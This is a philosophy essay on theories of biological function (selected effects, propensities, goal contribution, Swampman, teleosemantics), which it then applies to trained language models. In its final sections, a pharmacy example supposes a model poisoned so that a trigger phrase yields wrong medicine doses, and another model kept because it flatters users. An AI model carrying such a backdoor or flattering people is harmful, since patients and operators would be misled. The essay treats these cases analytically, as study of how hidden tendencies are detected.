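The butterflies do not support that conclusion, because they also differ in the present. A bird that eats a monarch gets a nasty meal, while one that eats a viceroy gets a good one. The viceroy's colours also protect it only while monarchs are common enough for birds to learn to avoid those colours. A propensity theorist can cite these present facts to distinguish warning from deception.

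The historical explanation also has limits. Garson cites the ruff, a wading bird in which about 1 per cent of males look like females. Past selection may help explain why such males exist, but the disguise's function does not by itself explain why they are so rare.

Brusse, Bourrat and Griffiths go further in *Are biological traits explained by their 'selected effect' functions?*, arguing that selected-effect functions explain traits only when selection is simple. In more complex cases, they say, the function leaves out the information that matters. Suppose large males win more fights but starve more often in dry years. The share of large males then depends on the balance between these two effects, but "the function of large size is to win fights" mentions only one. Kingsbury replies that this criticism misunderstands the aims of the selected-effects account. If the account is meant to give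 only part of the explanation, as Garson says, the criticism does not refute it. But Dewey asks in *Pressing Christie, Brusse, et al.'s Objection* why functions should rest on selected effects in particular when other factors are just as necessary to explain why a trait is common.

### Does selection presuppose function?

Another argument against the selected-effects account is that it gets the order of events backwards. *Biological functions are causes, not effects* (García-Valdecasas and Deacon, 2023) describes natural selection as a passive filter that lets some traits through to the next generation and blocks others, but does not build hearts or pump blood.

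1. Selection can act only if organisms already do the work of staying alive and produce more offspring than will survive.
2. It favoured hearts that pumped well because their pumping was already keeping animals alive.
3. So selection presupposes working traits and does not explain how they come to work.
4. If a heart's pumping can be a function only because of earlier selection, that selection must have favoured a heart that was already functioning, which needs still earlier selection, and so on without end.

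They also make two criticisms that apply only to what they call "bare" versions of the account, which count any inherited feature as selected. On these versions, the heart's red colour would have a function. Millikan and Neander avoid this result by requiring that selection favoured a trait *for* the effect in question.

The first three steps seem right, and a selected-effects theorist can accept them. The regress in step 4 begins only if a useful effect must be a function before selection can favour it. But the earliest hearts could pump usefully without having the function of pumping, and later hearts could acquire that function because the earlier ones had pumped.

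No selected-effects theorist seems to have published a reply to García-Valdecasas and Deacon's argument, but Hundertmark gave the essential answer in 2024 when discussing a similar claim. He grants that selection requires useful effects and that goal-contribution theorists have identified a real property of traits. He denies that this shows the property to be a function. For that, they would have to prove that the property fits the standard examples, separates functions from side effects and allows for malfunction.

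This answer stops the regress, but it also means that the selected-effects function does nothing to keep an animal alive. García-Valdecasas and Deacon want functions to be causes, so they propose to identify a function by the work an organism does at each moment against its own tendency to run down, as when a mammal's metabolism replaces the heat escaping from its skin. This explains how the animal stays alive, but not why mammals are warm-blooded. In a footnote, they themselves say that showing how a trait contributes to fitness is not enough to explain why it is common. That explanation also requires that the trait contributed more to fitness than its alternatives did.

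Rama (2025), in *Function and Selection Beyond Externalism*, tries to combine the two ideas. He agrees that there is "no selection without function", and argues that the way an organism regulates its interactions with its surroundings gives its traits functions, and that these functions then cause selection. He keeps selected functions, but links them to how a trait first arose as well as to why it persists.

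### Heart sounds, hair and a headache

An account based on present benefit also has to exclude accidental benefits. The sound of a heartbeat helps doctors detect disease. Hundertmark, Roloff and Bellazzi, in *Selection is Inescapable (Part 2)*, mention the singer Rita Marley, whose dreadlocks may have saved her life by slowing a bullet. The headache in Dong and Piccinini's example saved a man from a bomb. Each effect helped somebody survive, but few people would call any of them a function.

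The headache and hair examples are easy cases for the propensity theory. Headaches don't tend to keep people away from bombs, since a headache is as likely to send someone towards an explosion as away from it. Hair may have a slight tendency to slow bullets, but so few people are shot through their hair that this adds almost nothing to anyone's chance of survival. Heart sounds are a harder case because doctors routinely use them in diagnosis.

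Bigelow and Pargetter reply that the heart's sound is an unavoidable by-product of pumping. It helps the patient survive without contributing to its own persistence, because hearts would go on making it even if no doctor listened. They suggest that a careful version of their theory might exclude such automatic contributions, but they do not provide one.

Counting an effect as a function only if the trait would disappear without it would rule out the heart sounds, but it would also rule out too many other effects. Feathers, for example, keep a bird warm and help it fly. If either benefit alone would be enough to keep feathers in the population, losing one would not make feathers disappear, so under this rule neither effect would be a function.

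A narrower rule would exclude only traits that an animal could not lack, given how the rest of its body works. Feathers would keep both of their functions, because a bird could lack feathers, but heart sounds would be excluded, because a beating heart has to make some noise. This is closer to what Bigelow and Pargetter say, but it also excludes some by-products that animals depend on. Working muscles always give off heat, which helps keep a mammal warm. Because that heat is unavoidable, warming the body would not be a function of the heat from a running animal's legs. Shivering could still have that function, because an animal could fail to shiver.

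The reply also changes the theory. Bigelow and Pargetter defined a trait's function by what the trait does for the creature that has it. They now also ask whether the trait contributes to its own persistence, whereas their original definition did not address why traits persist.

### Could natural selection act on it?

Goal-contribution theorists exclude accidents by requiring a contribution to be regular. Dong and Piccinini admit that earlier versions of their account left "regular enough" vague, and they suggest a possible test: the contribution must be reliable and important enough that natural selection could act on it. A headache that happens to keep someone away from a bomb fails this test, because people who get headaches do not leave more children by avoiding bombs. Sperm pass it, even though few of them fertilize an egg.

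How strict the test is depends on what "could" means. A common rule of thumb in population genetics is that selection outweighs chance when a trait's relative advantage is greater than about 1/(2N), where N is the number of breeding individuals. In an invented case, salt from dried sweat repels a rare parasite and adds 0.000005 to an animal's chance of survival. Selection could favour the salt in a population of a million, where the threshold is 0.0000005, but not in a population of a thousand, where it is 0.0005. The salt would therefore have a function only in the large population, although it protects each animal equally well in both. Dong and Piccinini could avoid this by fixing a standard population size, but nothing in biology seems to determine what that size should be.

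The test may not exclude heart sounds either. Suppose some people inherit louder hearts, so doctors detect their heart disease earlier and they have slightly more children. Selection could then act on the loudness of the heartbeat, so alerting doctors would be one of its functions. Dong and Piccinini might accept this as a minor function, but they would then give up the common view that it is not a function at all.

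Hundertmark mainly objects that the test makes selection inescapable after all, because it counts only effects that selection could favour as functions. Dong and Piccinini had tried to forestall this objection by pointing out that, on their view, selection can favour an effect because it is a function, whereas selected-effects theorists hold that an effect is a function because selection favoured it.

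They are right that their test does not require any history. Sugar is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water, and likewise selection could act on an effect that it has never acted on before. The test is close to Bigelow and Pargetter's more general theory, which defines a function as a propensity for selection. Hundertmark's objection therefore shows that the account needs the *concept* of selection, which is less than selected-effects theorists want.

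The reversed explanation is harder to defend. If being a function *means* being something that selection could favour, then "selection can favour it because it is a function" is as circular as the sentence Bigelow and Pargetter attacked. To avoid this, Dong and Piccinini have to say that a trait's contribution to the organism's goals explains why selection can favour it, and that selection only sets how large a contribution must be to count as a function.

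### The first bacterium with a new enzyme

Dong and Piccinini think their account has an advantage with new traits. They imagine a mutation that allows a bacterium to digest a new kind of sugar. Because this helps the bacterium survive right away, they say the mutation has a function right away. Hundertmark and colleagues ask how a single bacterium can meet a requirement of regularity.

If "regular" refers to how often traits of a type have helped, the first bacterium fails the requirement, because there are no others like it. If we count each molecule of sugar that the enzyme breaks down, like each beat of a new heart valve, the enzyme would soon have a record of success. But it would have no function when it broke down the first molecule, and would acquire one at some vague point later that day.

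The selectability test gives a better answer. Selection could favour the enzyme from the start, since any bacterium that had it would grow faster wherever the sugar was present. This is true even if the first bacterium dies before it divides. But on this test the enzyme has its function because of what it would do, rather than what such enzymes regularly do. Dong and Piccinini can therefore give the first bacterium's enzyme a function only by adopting something very like the propensity theory, as they did to deal with epidemics.

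Hundertmark, Roloff and Bellazzi, in *Selection is Inescapable (Part 1)*, reply that new traits are rarely wholly new. In the evolution of the eye, a flat patch of light-detecting cells later folded, which made it sensitive to the direction of the light. On their view, the first folded patch inherited the function of detecting light. Its sensitivity to direction was a lucky benefit, and became a function only after selection had favoured it. A useful trait that appeared from nowhere would have no function, because it would not be supposed to do anything.

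This works well for the eye, because the folded patch still detects light, but less well for an enzyme that loses its old ability as it gains the new one. Suppose the mutated enzyme digests the new sugar but can no longer digest the old one, and only the new sugar is available. On Hundertmark and colleagues' view, the enzyme has inherited the function of digesting the old sugar, so it is malfunctioning while it keeps the bacterium alive. They could accept this and call it a lucky malfunction, as some mutations surely are. But that description would tell a microbiologist little about what the enzyme does for this bacterium.

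Dong and Piccinini add an example in which no new gene has to arise. Bacteria can pick up DNA from their surroundings, from other bacteria or from viruses. A bacterium that receives a gene for resistance to an antibiotic becomes resistant immediately, and Dong and Piccinini say that the gene has the function of protecting it whether or not selection ever favoured the gene. Hundertmark points out that transferred DNA has a selection history of its own. If the gene spread among other bacteria because it protected them from the antibiotic, a copy of it has that function wherever it ends up, so the selected-effects account and its rival imply the same function.

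The two accounts disagree only if the gene did something else before the transfer. For example, it might have made a pump that removed a waste product from the donor, and the same pump might happen to remove the antibiotic from the recipient. Protection against the antibiotic would then be a new effect, like the mutated enzyme's digestion of the new sugar, and the same dispute would arise.

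## Systems whose history is missing, unknown or irrelevant, including trained AI models

A gene that passes between bacteria has a history, even if philosophers disagree about whether it is the relevant one. Some imaginary cases have no history, such as Bigelow and Pargetter's five-minute-old world and Swampman, whom the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined in 1987. Swampman forms by chance in a swamp and matches Davidson atom for atom.

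### No history, an unknown history and an outdated one

Hearts in the five-minute-old world have functions on forward-looking accounts but not on the selected-effects account. The contrast is this sharp only if the world began by chance. Bigelow and Pargetter point out that if a creator had planned the animals, a theory that bases functions on either selection or intention would still assign functions to their organs.

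A surgeon in this world could still treat diseased hearts, and her textbooks would be right about what hearts do for the body but wrong about why people have them. Anyone who thinks a function claim must explain why a trait exists can therefore accept, as Millikan does, that things that arise by chance have no functions. The example counts against this view but does not refute it.

William Harvey, by contrast, studied hearts that had a long history of selection, but he knew nothing about it. He calculated that the heart pumps out more blood in half an hour than the whole body contains, so the same blood must go round again. He also tied cords round people's arms to show that blood flows out through the arteries and back through the veins. Millikan's comparison with water applies to Harvey's case but not to the five-minute-old world, which has no such history to discover.

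Sometimes people know a thing's history, but that history no longer seems to matter. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, give the example of Play-Doh, which its manufacturer first sold as a wallpaper cleaner. It became a toy after children began to play with it and the company added colours and moulds to make it a better one. WD-40's makers developed the spray to drive water out of machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but Grzankowski and colleagues deny that it is one, because there is little evidence that the company has changed the basic product to make it lubricate better.

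Bigelow and Pargetter's more general theory implies that WD-40 has the function of lubricating if people are likely to choose it for that. It also implies that Play-Doh became a toy when people began buying it for children, before anyone added colours. This seems the better answer for a customer who wants to know whether the spray is for loosening hinges, but someone asking why the spray has its particular formula needs to know that it was developed to displace water.

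### Explaining thought by function

Swampman matters most to philosophers who use functions to explain how thoughts can be about things. A mental representation is a state, such as a pattern of brain activity, that represents the world as being a certain way, and its content is the condition under which it is correct. Teleosemantics is the view that these states get their content from biological functions. On this view, a pattern of activity in a toad's brain represents prey because its function is to occur when prey is present. If a scrap of paper triggers the activity, the activity is not performing its function, so the toad misrepresents the paper as prey.

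According to Hundertmark's *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (2023), most teleosemanticists base these functions on history, so they must deny that Swampman believes anything, even though he would say everything Davidson would have said. Critics also object that we often do not know the relevant history, and that content would have no causal power if it depended on the past. Some philosophers have therefore combined teleosemantics with a forward-looking theory of function.

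Timothy Schroeder, for example, bases functions on regulation by feedback, such as the control of body temperature. On his theory, brain activity represents prey if some system regulates that activity to match the presence of prey. Nanay applies his modal theory to what he calls pragmatic representations, which guide actions directly. Someone picking up a cup needs to represent its position, size and weight. A brain state represents the cup's weight if carrying information about the weight would contribute to the person's inclusive fitness.

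Hundertmark argues that both theories face a dilemma because they require parts of the brain to have certain dispositions. Whether a part has a disposition depends on which facts about the body and surroundings we hold fixed.

1. Suppose we hold fixed the organism's actual body and surroundings. A blindfolded man's visual system would not correct its errors, so on Schroeder's theory his visual images would have no content. On Nanay's theory, an animal with no possible mates and no relatives to help could not improve its fitness by carrying information about anything. It would have no pragmatic representations, and so would not be acting when it moved. Both results are implausible.
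2. Suppose instead that these conditions only stop the disposition from showing itself, as cling film stops a sugar cube from dissolving in water without making the sugar insoluble. We then have to say which conditions are standard. For vision they include light, healthy eyes and intact nerves. Hundertmark argues that these are the conditions in which everything works as designed, and that for organisms "design" refers to past selection.
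3. So a forward-looking version of teleosemantics either makes content too easy to lose or depends on history after all.

The second step is the weak one because Hundertmark takes the connection between normal conditions and design from Neander, who defends a selected-effects account, and Neander's opponents need not accept it. We can say that the standard conditions for dissolving sugar exclude cling film without knowing the sugar's history. Garson and Piccinini also define appropriate situations without mentioning history, as those in which a trait typically does some good.

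Hundertmark allows that a forward-looking theorist might define standard conditions without appealing to history, but says nobody can claim success until the definition also works for Swampman. He thinks the most promising solution is to base functions on what *types* of state or mechanism do, as Piccinini does. But he doubts this would help with Swampman, and the doubt is reasonable, because it isn't clear which types Swampman's parts belong to.

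### What to compare a unique object with

Boorse's reference classes are age groups of one sex of a species. If descent determines species membership, Swampman belongs to no species, so no reference class sets a standard for his heart. We could instead classify him by resemblance and compare him with men of 70, Davidson's age in 1987. If Davidson had a badly narrowed coronary artery, Swampman would have one too, and it would be malfunctioning by comparison with those of other men of 70.

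But Swampman resembles exact duplicates of Davidson even more closely than he resembles other men of 70, and he may be the only such duplicate. If he is the only member of his reference class, the average is whatever he does and the standard deviation is zero, so nothing in him could fall below what is typical.

A goal-contribution theorist could answer that the right class is the one that best predicts how Swampman's body works. Doctors could use what they have learned from other men of 70 to predict how his artery will respond to a drug. This is a good reason to use that class, but only if other men exist. If Swampman were the only living thing in the universe, he would have no class to belong to. The theorist would then have to judge each part of Swampman by what the rest of the body needs, as Barandiaran does, or accept that the parts have functions but cannot malfunction.

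The propensity theory can still assign functions to a unique creature. Swampman is much more likely to survive the next hour with a heart than without one, whether or not anyone else has a heart. The theory therefore has more trouble accounting for malfunction in a unique creature than for function.

A historical theory can also give Swampman functions if it counts very recent history. According to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025), the philosopher Nicholas Shea recognises three processes that can stabilise what a system does: natural selection, contributing to the system's own persistence, and learning from feedback. On this view, Swampman's heart would have no function when he first appeared, but it would soon acquire one because its beating would have helped to keep him alive.

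### Training as a history of selection

AI systems also acquire their abilities by learning from feedback. A large language model is a network of simple computing units that takes in text and calculates the probability of each possible next token, usually a word or part of a word. What it does depends on its weights, billions of numbers that set how strongly the units affect one another. During pre-training, a program compares the model's predictions with the actual next tokens in a huge collection of text and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, or "loss".

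Developers often continue training the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and a second network learns to predict their preferences. A program then adjusts the model until the second network gives its answers high scores.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training is a form of artificial selection. Weights that reduce error tend to last through training, just as traits that increase fitness tend to last through evolution. They conclude that a configuration of weights has a function, which depends on its role in reducing the loss. Mutations are random, whereas training programs are designed to move the weights towards lower loss, but they do not think this difference matters, because both processes supply a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal pursuit of it.

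Selection does not seem to require random variation, since a breeder who could choose every mutation would still be selecting. Copying is a more serious difference between training and natural selection. On Millikan's definition, an item has a function because it is a copy of earlier items that did the same thing, but training usually adjusts a single set of weights without producing copies of it.

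Grzankowski and colleagues describe a formal parallel that partly answers this objection. In a simple model of reinforcement learning, a response that succeeds gains weight, which makes the system more likely to choose it again. If we treat these weights as shares of a population, the model describes a fitter type spreading while its rivals decline. But the organisms in this parallel correspond to competing responses, not to the parts of a network. A historical theorist who wants to assign functions to those parts may do better to drop the copying requirement, as Shea does for learning.

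On any of these theories, a part doesn't have a function just because it survived training. Training can leave a weight in place because changing it would have made no difference to the loss. Such a weight is like the heart's red colour, which persisted although selection didn't favour it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, use training history to argue that some language models represent the world, and not only text. One objection is that a model trained on text has never encountered the things the text describes. They reply that most people have never encountered enriched uranium either, but can think about it because they learned of it from others, and that a language model is connected to things through other people in the same way.

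But representation also requires a standard by which the model can misrepresent the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière find this standard by distinguishing a model's proximate function, predicting the next word, from its ultimate functions, what it has to achieve by predicting words. If raters prefer truthful answers, their feedback gives the model the ultimate function of stating facts. A false answer is then a failure, even if it is likely text. They add that a few worked examples in a prompt may give a model a temporary function, such as matching colour names to numerical codes, which it loses when the task ends.

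### What training selects for

Williams agrees that different kinds of training set different standards of success. He imagines that Poland has moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone has heard. When asked for the capital, a model whose task is to predict likely text still succeeds by answering "Warsaw", but a model whose task is to answer truthfully fails. Williams argues that models with pre-training alone have the task of predicting text, because pre-training doesn't discourage a false answer that is also the most likely one. Human feedback can select against false answers *because* they are false.

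*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, questions whether training provides the kind of selection history that teleosemantics requires. It argues that the internal states of a pre-trained model represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs rather than the world. Adding this possibility to Williams's example, along with a later stage when the raters know about the move but most text is out of date, distinguishes three standards.

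| Standard of success | Answer "Warsaw" before the news spreads | Answer "Warsaw" when raters know but most text is out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest next word | Success | Success |
| What raters believe | Success | Failure |
| The facts | Failure | Failure |

The challenge is strongest where raters share a mistake, because their feedback then favours the mistake. But raters often believe something because it is true, so the facts may also help to explain why training favoured an answer. Shea makes a similar argument about frogs, which snap at any small dark thing that flies past. The habit lasted because enough of those things were nutritious, so a snap at an inedible one is a failure. A critic could answer that a model is rewarded for any answer the raters believe to be true, even if it is false, whereas a frog gets no nourishment from an inedible object.

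The result may therefore depend on the kind of feedback. If a program tests the code that a model writes, the reward depends on whether the code runs, not on what anyone believes about it. The 2026 paper also argues that the question matters less than one might expect because, at least in the case of understanding, a system can have competence relevant to the world even if its states are not about the world.

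Even if training determines what the whole model is for, it does not determine what the parts do. Williams points out that a model could use an accurate internal map of countries and capitals only to predict text. To test for this, he suggests altering the model's internal activity to match either the real capitals or the statistics of word use more closely, and seeing which change improves its performance more. The two can differ because "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". The experiment involves only the present model, and on Williams's view history is needed only to decide what counts as better performance.

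### A model with undisclosed training

Suppose a pharmacy chain installs a language model to answer questions about medicines. The developer has released the weights but disclosed nothing about the training. Like Harvey, the pharmacists are dealing with something whose history they don't know. To assign functions to the model's parts, a forward-looking theory needs an end that the parts contribute to, an environment in which they do so, and a standard they can fail to meet.

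Survival is an awkward goal to assign to a model, since its weights do not repair themselves and persist because people store and run them. On Bigelow and Pargetter's general theory, a part's functions would be whichever of its effects make people likely to choose or keep the model. This gives sensible results if pharmacists keep the model for its accuracy, but if they keep it because it flatters them, flattery is one of its functions.

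The pharmacists' own goals are a better choice. On Boorse's definition, a part of the model performs a function when it contributes to a goal they are using the model to pursue, such as giving patients the right dose. A forger who used the same model to write false prescriptions would have a different goal, so the same part could perform a different function for him.

A model might also have goals of its own. Some models work as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Suppose one orders stock for the pharmacies and finds another way to complete the order whenever a supplier's website fails. Its behaviour is plastic and persistent, so it may be goal-directed in the same sense as a homing missile. Its parts could then have functions relative to its goal, even if the pharmacists have a different goal.

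### Can anyone measure a model's goals?

In 2024, Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a way to measure goal-directedness. They consider a system directed towards an outcome to the extent that one can predict its choices by assuming it chooses the best way to reach that outcome. Their example is a mouse that may be looking for cheese in a maze. Suppose it passes ten junctions with two turnings each and always takes the one that leads to the cheese. A mouse that turned at random would do this, on average, only once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 trips.

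Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. They begin with three odd cases. In a maze without cheese, every route is equally good, so searching looks the same as wandering. A stone does as well as it can at reaching cheese, because it cannot move. A mouse near a black hole falls in whatever it does.

MacDermott and colleagues can answer that a system is never goal-directed towards an outcome it cannot affect, which seems the right result for the stone and the black hole. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that whether the mouse affects the outcome depends on how someone models the situation. The empty maze is a harder case, because a hungry mouse may be looking for cheese there, like Scheffler's cat at the empty mousehole. Measuring the mouse's goal requires evidence of what it would do if there were cheese.

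Their more general objection is that the same behaviour fits many goals. The mouse may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, any food or relief from hunger. An experimenter can separate some of these goals by offering it bread, but there will always be finer distinctions to test. The calculation also becomes impractical with a second mouse, because each mouse's best move may depend on what the other is likely to do.

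Looking inside a system does not obviously help identify its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They then trained other programs to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but these did no better than chance. They conclude that many different arrangements of weights can serve the same goal. However, their programs examined only the raw weights, and anyone who gave the networks some examples to sort could probably have told the two groups apart.

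Rajcic and Søgaard discuss another method, which Everitt and colleagues proposed in 2025. Everitt and colleagues measure what a model can do in controlled conditions, calculate the best result it could achieve with those abilities, and see how close it comes. This helps distinguish a model that lacks a goal from one that has the goal but cannot reach it. Rajcic and Søgaard do not object if other researchers use measures that rest on assumptions as practical tools, provided they state the assumptions, but would rather observe how agents behave in realistic simulations.

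Their argument shows that any measurement is relative to a goal and a way of modelling the situation. Once a researcher has specified the goal, the possible actions and the model, how well the goal predicts the system's choices is still a fact about the system, not a matter of opinion. But several goals may predict those choices equally well, and then the measurement cannot determine which one the system has.

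For a theory of function, this often makes little difference. The mouse's nose has the function of detecting smells whether the mouse wants cheese or food in general. But if the possible goals would give a part different functions, the researcher has to choose between them, which makes the theory more like Cummins's.

### Deployment and identical copies

The pharmacists should judge the model's parts by what they do in deployment in the shops, because that is where the pharmacists pursue their goals. A published test can be as unlike the shops as a zoo is unlike the Arctic. A part that helps only with exam puzzles no customer asks about may raise the test score without having any function in the shops. Before the model goes into use, the pharmacists have to estimate what customers will ask. If those questions later change, the functions of the parts may change too, even if the weights stay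 the same.

The standard of failure is harder to set, because every shop runs an exact copy of the model. If the model makes a certain mistake, every copy makes it, so no copy does worse than the typical copy. Comparing the model with other companies' models raises the reference-class problem again, since those models may have different designs and purposes. The pharmacists could compare the model with what its developer intended, but the developer has not told them.

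Comparing copies does help when only one copy changes. If a disk error alters some weights in one shop's copy, a part is malfunctioning if it no longer does what it does in the other copies and its loss makes the answers worse. But if the error happened before anyone copied the file, every shop has the damaged part, and comparing copies won't reveal the damage, as with the epidemic that blinds everyone. Comparing the file with an earlier version would reveal it, but the judgment would then depend on the file's history.

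### One component, with invented figures

Suppose engineers working for the pharmacies study K, a group of units in the model that is active when a question mentions milligrams or micrograms. They find out what K contributes by using ablation, which Goldstein and Levinstein describe as deactivating part of a network to see how important that part is to performance. All the figures in the table are invented.

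| Kind of question | Share of questions in the shops | Share of questions in a published test | Correct answers with K | Correct answers without K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doses that mix the two units | 10% | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Other doses | 30% | 50% | 92% | 92% |
| General questions | 60% | 0% | 95% | 96% |
| All questions in the shops | 100% | – | 93.6% | 90.2% |
| All questions in the test | – | 100% | 91% | 71% |

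In the shops, K raises the share of correct answers by 3.4 percentage points. It adds 0.10 × 40 = 4 points on questions that mix the units, and loses 0.60 × 1 = 0.6 points by slightly interfering with general questions. On the test it adds 20 points, almost six times as much, because half of the test questions mix the units.

As with dark wings on a moth, the result also depends on what replaces K. The engineers could set K's activity to zero, as in the table, or to its average. Suppose that with average activity the model answers 70 per cent of the mixed-unit questions correctly and does as well as before on the others. K then adds only 0.10 × 20 = 2 points in the shops. On either comparison, K contributes to the pharmacists' goal. If replacing K had made no difference, the engineers would still have had to check whether another part had compensated, as one kidney can for the other.

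Ablation shows that K helps but not how. To find out, the engineers can give the model a question about 5 milligrams and replace only K's activity with its activity for the same question about 5 micrograms. If the model then works out the dose as though the question had said micrograms, K is carrying information about the unit. Researchers have used this kind of intervention on a small model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Goldstein and Levinstein report that altering the activity that represented the state of the board also changed the moves the model predicted.

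If K passes this test, the engineers can say that its function, relative to the pharmacists' goal, is to keep track of units. They don't need to know whether K developed during training on recipes, chemistry lessons or prescriptions.

Now suppose that K does not respond to "mcg", a common abbreviation for micrograms, and that the model gets questions with this abbreviation wrong. K is not malfunctioning by comparison with the other copies, because it ignores "mcg" in all of them. It is not malfunctioning on Garson and Piccinini's theory either, because K never helps with questions that use the abbreviation, so they are not among the situations in which it typically does some good. The pharmacists have a serious problem, but on this theory it is a limitation in what K can do.

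Some people will find that verdict too lenient, since K's job is to track units and "mcg" is a unit. They could describe the function more broadly, so that K ought to handle the abbreviation too. The pharmacists' needs support this broader description, but the ablation figures do not. Needs alone cannot show that the failure is K's, because every other part of the model also fails to recognise the abbreviation.

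### Training history as evidence

The pharmacists would still have good reason to want the training records. Testing can cover only a tiny fraction of the questions people might ask, and the records may show where errors are likely. If the training text contained almost nothing about medicines for animals, the engineers should test questions about dogs and horses. If raters rewarded confident answers, the model may sound certain even when it is wrong.

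Suppose one model in 1,000 has a hidden tendency to give wrong doses whenever a question contains a certain odd phrase. Engineers ask a model 10,000 questions, none of which contains the phrase, and it shows no sign of the tendency. The probability that it has the tendency stays at about 0.001, because a model with the tendency would have done just as well. The engineers then obtain the training records and find that somebody paired the phrase with wrong doses in hundreds of examples. If 60 per cent of models with such training acquire the tendency, the probability rises to 0.6.

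The records matter here because the engineers cannot work out everything the model would do by inspecting billions of weights. Let D be the claim that the model has the tendency, H its training history, and W a complete description of its weights, its software and the conditions in which it runs. Then in general

P(D | H) ≠ P(D), but P(D | W, H) = P(D | W).

The model's history is evidence about the tendency, but someone who knew everything about the present model and could work out the consequences would learn nothing more from it. An identical file that came into existence by chance, like Swampman, would give the same wrong doses in response to the phrase.

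A selected-effects theorist can accept all of this, because it concerns dispositions and not functions. If learning counts as selection, this theorist can say that the weights behind the wrong doses have the function of producing them, because training strengthened those weights for that effect. A forward-looking theorist who uses the pharmacists' goals would say that producing wrong doses is not a function of any part of the model, though it could be one relative to a saboteur's goals. Both theorists would predict the same result when a customer types the phrase. If the developer retrains the model until the phrase has no effect, the old records will still be accurate, but they will no longer be a reason to expect wrong doses.
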